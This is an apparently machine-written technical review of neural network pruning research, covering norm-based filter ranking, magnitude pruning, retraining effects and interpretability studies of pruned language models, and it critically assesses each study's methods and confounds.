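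*Studying the Plasticity in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks using Random Pruning* (2018) gives a different argument against ranking filters by norm. Keeping the half of a VGG-16 layer's filters with the largest norms leaves a skewed distribution of norms, but after retraining the norms eventually follow a bell curve. This is weak evidence that pruning removed the wrong filters. Huang and colleagues found that the filters in most trained layers look like random draws from a bell curve, so retraining might produce the same distribution whichever filters were kept.

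### Training the pruned shape from scratch

In *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018) compared pruned and retrained networks with networks of the same shape trained from new random weights. For pruning by filter norm, they used the same shapes as Li and colleagues. They trained the new networks either for as many epochs as the original network or, since a smaller network needs less computation per epoch, for longer. The longer training used about as much computation as the original network's training on the ten-class test, and at most that much on ImageNet.

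| Network | Unpruned | Pruned by norm and retrained | New weights, same epochs | New weights, longer training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ten classes | 93.63 | 93.41 | 93.62 | 93.78 |
| ResNet-56, ten classes | 93.14 | 92.67 | 92.54 | 93.05 |
| ResNet-110, ten classes | 93.14 | 92.69 | 92.89 | 93.60 |
| ResNet-34, ImageNet | 73.31 | 72.29 | 72.55 | 72.91 |

The ten-class results are averages over five seeds, so the gaps can be compared with their standard errors. For VGG-16, longer training from new weights scored 0.37 points higher, about four times the standard error of the difference. For a more lightly pruned ResNet-56, it scored 0.12 points higher, only slightly more than one standard error.

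In this method the engineer decides in advance how many filters each layer keeps, so the pruned network has the same shape whichever filters are removed. If that network trains as well from new random weights as from inherited ones, the engineer cannot tell from the final accuracy whether the norm selected the right filters, because even a useless ranking would pass the test.

Li and colleagues had reported the opposite. Their pruned ResNet-56 had an error of 6.94% after retraining, compared with 8.69% for a network of the same shape trained from new weights. Liu and colleagues suggest that earlier comparisons of this kind used poorly chosen settings or trained the new network with too little computation.

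The same objection applies to their own retraining, which lasted only 20 epochs on ImageNet at the lowest learning rate from the original training. *Dynamical Isometry* (2021) reports that a ResNet-34 pruned by l1 norm and retrained for 90 epochs with a better learning-rate schedule is more accurate than one trained from scratch, so changing the retraining schedule was enough to reverse the conclusion. Cheng and colleagues also found that retraining generally does better than training from scratch, clearly so on ImageNet. Even where retraining does better, this shows only that the inherited weights were useful, and the weights in a random half of the filters might have been just as useful.

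A ranking can also be useful for deciding how many channels each layer should keep. Liu and colleagues used Network Slimming, which ranks gammas across the whole network, to prune 60% of the channels of a VGG-16. One layer went from 512 channels to about 48, while another kept all 128. They then took layer widths found this way and trained networks with them from scratch. These networks matched the accuracy of evenly pruned ones with as little as a fifth of the parameters. The advantage often disappeared on ResNets and DenseNets, where the method had pruned the stages almost evenly.

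The results differ for single weights. After 60% of ResNet-50's convolution weights were removed by magnitude, retraining gave 76.09% accuracy on ImageNet, almost the same as the unpruned network's 76.15%. Training the same sparse network from new weights reached at most 74.91%.

### Magnitude against more complex methods

In *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019) ran more than 4,000 experiments on pruning single weights in a translation model and ResNet-50. At sparsities from 50% to 98%, they compared magnitude pruning with random pruning and two more complex methods. One of these, variational dropout, learns how much noise each weight tolerates and removes the weights that tolerate the most. The other penalises the number of nonzero weights. They gave every method the same number of training steps and pruned gradually during training.

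On the translation model, the complex methods did slightly better at low and medium sparsity, and magnitude pruning did best at high sparsity. On ResNet-50, magnitude pruning and variational dropout were about equal at most sparsity levels, but variational dropout did better at the highest. The penalty on nonzero weights never produced a sparse ResNet-50 that still worked well.

Gale and colleagues then left the first layer of ResNet-50 unpruned, pruned the last layer to only 80% sparsity, and trained for 1.5 times as long. At 80% overall sparsity, the network scored 76.52%, compared with 76.69% for the unpruned network with ordinary training. The extra training may account for part of that result.

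Removing weights by magnitude also beat removing them at random, but the comparison isn't entirely fair because only the weights removed by magnitude could return later in training, if their gradients made them grow. The experiments therefore don't separate the benefit of choosing small weights from the benefit of restoring weights removed by mistake.

They also took the sparse networks found by magnitude pruning and trained them from new random weights. These networks never matched the originals, even with twice as many training steps, and the gap widened with sparsity. This agrees with the ImageNet results of Liu and colleagues. So when single weights are pruned to high sparsity, final accuracy depends on more than the shape of the network.

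### How retraining hides a poor choice

Retraining can restore the performance of a network that has lost important but replaceable filters, and it can even reverse a ranking. In the three-predictor regression example, dropping the predictor with the smallest coefficient increases the error less than dropping either of the others if the remaining coefficients stay fixed, but more if the analyst refits them.

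Retraining can repair a language model that pruning has badly damaged. *Small LLMs* (2026) compares several methods for removing half of a model. One method, which narrows the layers, left a model nearly broken, but after retraining on 50 billion tokens, that model was about as good as those pruned by the other methods. Perplexity right after pruning predicted final quality poorly. Feng and colleagues found a similar pattern in image networks, where the loss right after pruning was almost unrelated to accuracy after retraining.

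Smaller repairs can have a similar effect. Adjusting the remaining weights on calibration data nearly closed the gap between magnitude pruning and SparseGPT on one Qwen2.5 model. According to *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression*, the gap disappears as models get larger, and magnitude pruning sometimes slightly beats SparseGPT. When the weights aren't adjusted, part of the advantage of more complex scores therefore seems to come from compensating for the missing adjustment.

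Retraining does not always hide the effect of a poor choice of weights to prune. It could not restore the accuracy of the ResNet-18 that Gonon and colleagues had rescaled and then pruned heavily by magnitude. When Jang and colleagues kept training OPT-125M while they pruned it, ranking by curvature still beat ranking by magnitude. A clear difference after equal retraining is therefore strong evidence that the choice of weights mattered, but finding no difference is weak evidence that it didn't.

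An engineer who always retrains after removing filters may not care whether those filters did little or the network learned to replace them. The difference matters if someone later uses the ranking to remove filters without retraining, or cites it as evidence about what the filters do.

### Small weights and difficult tasks

Two studies of language models that share some authors seem to conflict about small weights. In *The Emergence of Essential Sparsity in Large Pre-trained Models*, Jaiswal, Liu and colleagues (2023) removed the smallest weights from pretrained models in a single step, then trained each model on a specific task with the removed weights held at zero. They define essential sparsity as the point beyond which removing slightly more weights lowers performance by more than 1% relative to the unpruned model.

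Removing 21.5% of the weights this way from BERT-base, a small language model, caused no drop in performance on the tasks tested. The paper describes the pruning as "one-shot without re-training", but this means only that choosing the weights required no training. In most tests, the pruned model was then trained on the task, so the result is about performance after adaptation. The turning point came earlier on some tasks than on others.

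Jaiswal and colleagues compared this method with one that takes much more compute. The second method trains on a task, removes the smallest weights, restores the rest to their pretrained values and repeats. Within the range of essential sparsity, the two sets of kept weights had a similarity above 98%. Two random sets that each keep 78.5% of the weights would have a similarity of about 78.5%, so chance doesn't explain the agreement. The sets probably agree because training on a task changes pretrained weights very little, so the smallest ones stay small. Since both methods rank by magnitude, the comparison doesn't test whether magnitude works better than choosing weights at random.

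Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023) claim in *Junk DNA Hypothesis* that small weights hold knowledge needed for difficult tasks. They made tasks harder in several ways, such as giving the model less training data, fewer worked examples or more answers to choose from. The harder the task, the more performance fell as they removed small weights. They could remove up to 14% of Vicuna-7B's weights without any drop in performance when the model was given five worked examples before a multiple-choice question, but not when it was given none. On some tasks, removing only 10% to 20% of the weights caused a large drop in accuracy.

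Part of this trend could come from the measure, which divides the drop in accuracy by the original accuracy. A model that has lost an ability can still guess. Suppose a model scores 75% on questions with two answers and 60% on a harder version with four. If pruning reduces it to guessing on both, its accuracy falls to 50% and 25%, which are losses of 33% and 58%. The harder version shows a larger loss even though the model has lost the ability to do both. This affects the multiple-choice comparisons but not, for example, those in which the model has to write out a fact.

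Yin and colleagues also tested whether training on the task could restore what the model had lost. They trained four versions of RoBERTa, another small language model:

| Small pretrained weights | During training on the task |
|---|---|
| Kept | Free to change |
| Kept | Frozen |
| Removed | Held at zero |
| Removed | Free to grow back |

Both versions that kept the small weights did better than both versions that removed them, even when the removed weights were allowed to grow back. Freezing 90% of the weights, starting with the smallest, did not reduce performance on three easier tasks, and freezing up to 70% caused no noticeable loss on harder ones. The small weights therefore mattered because of the values they already had, not because training could adjust them.

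This is good evidence that small weights are not worthless, but it doesn't show that the ranking is wrong, because the main experiments don't include random removal, which might have hurt the difficult tasks even more. The title calls the damage irreversible, but the experiments establish this only for training on a single task, which wouldn't be expected to restore general knowledge. By contrast, the model that recovered in *Small LLMs* was retrained on 50 billion tokens.

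The two studies are compatible. A model can lose a modest share of its smallest weights and still learn many ordinary tasks, while its performance on harder ones declines. An engineer who tests only easy tasks will overestimate how many weights they can safely remove.

### Looking inside pruned models

Task scores may also miss changes in how a model works. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) studied this with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite a model's internal vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is called a feature, and many features respond to a recognisable pattern in the text.

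Borobia and colleagues trained autoencoders on the original and pruned versions of three language models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. They counted a feature of the original model as surviving if it and a feature of the pruned model were each other's closest match and pointed in nearly the same direction. They did not retrain the models after pruning.

After magnitude pruning removed 30% of the weights in Gemma 3 1B, 76.0% of the features in the fifth that fired least often survived, compared with 14.6% in the fifth that fired most often. If this result is right, it would ease the worry that pruning destroys rare abilities first.

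A shared random start could also explain why some features match across models. Two autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starts shared less than 4% of their features, whereas autoencoders for the original and lightly pruned models shared 50% to 80%. The comparisons between models all use the same seed, so both autoencoders probably began with the same random directions. A feature that rarely fires gets few updates, so it may stay near its starting direction and match whether or not pruning preserved anything. Measuring how far the rare features moved during training would help settle this.

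How well a feature survives pruning is also a poor guide to its importance. Borobia and colleagues switched off features one at a time and found that removing those that had survived best changed the model's predictions by nearly the same amount as removing those that had survived worst. In the unpruned Gemma 3 1B, the average changes were 0.695 and 0.696 on their scale.

The study also shows that feature survival and perplexity can disagree as measures of damage. More features survived under Wanda than under magnitude pruning in every comparison at equal sparsity. The study reports that Wanda also had better perplexity throughout, but its figures for Gemma 3 1B show the reverse at low sparsity. With 20% of weights removed, perplexity rose from 64.2 to 93.8 under magnitude pruning and to 286 under Wanda.

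### Choosing the right name in GPT-2

*Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) gives the clearest recent evidence against ranking neurons by norm. It uses GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters, and a task in which the model completes a sentence with one of two names. If Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, the right answer is Mary. Attention heads move information between words in a transformer, and earlier research had identified 26 that do most of the computation for this task.

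In one experiment, 30% of the feed-forward neurons were removed without retraining, either those with the smallest incoming l2 norms or a random set. The model was also tested on a second task, in which it must complete a date range with a later year.

| Removed | Right name | Later year | Perplexity on simple stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.8% | 94.0% | 11.5 |
| 30% of neurons, smallest norms | 17.7% | 0.2% | 74.6 |
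| 30% of neurons, random | 35.6% | 33.8% | 102.1 |

Removing the neurons with the smallest norms gave better perplexity but did more damage on both tasks. The accuracy of 17.7% is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the model was systematically choosing the wrong name. All 26 attention heads were still in place, but one that normally copies the right name now gave 65% of its attention to the wrong name and 5% to the right one. A test that measured only perplexity, or only checked that these heads were present, would have missed the failure.

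A norm ranking worked much better for the attention heads. Removing the 30% of heads with the smallest query weights left the model with 51.4% accuracy on names and a perplexity of 23.4, compared with 36.4% and 140.1 after removing random heads. So a norm can be informative about one type of part and misleading about another, even within one small model.

The neuron result comes from only one small model and one random seed, so the neurons with the smallest norms were compared with a single random set. Faumi and Sumanathilaka removed the neurons with the smallest norms across the whole model but removed random neurons evenly from each layer, so the extra damage may come from the layers that lost the most neurons. Faumi and Sumanathilaka also did not fold the normalisation layers' gains into the weights, and doing so could change the ranking.

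A more serious problem is that the paper contradicts itself about which neurons it removed. It describes its method as removing the neurons with the lowest norms, but its explanation of the results says that pruning by magnitude removes the largest. Pruning by magnitude did more damage than random removal. This is strong evidence against the ranking in this model if the code removed the smallest neurons, but it is what the ranking would predict if the code removed the largest. Anyone who wants to rely on the result should check the code and repeat the test, removing the same number of neurons from each layer and adding removal of the largest neurons and of many random sets as controls. This takes little computation on a model this small, with 300 test sentences and no retraining.
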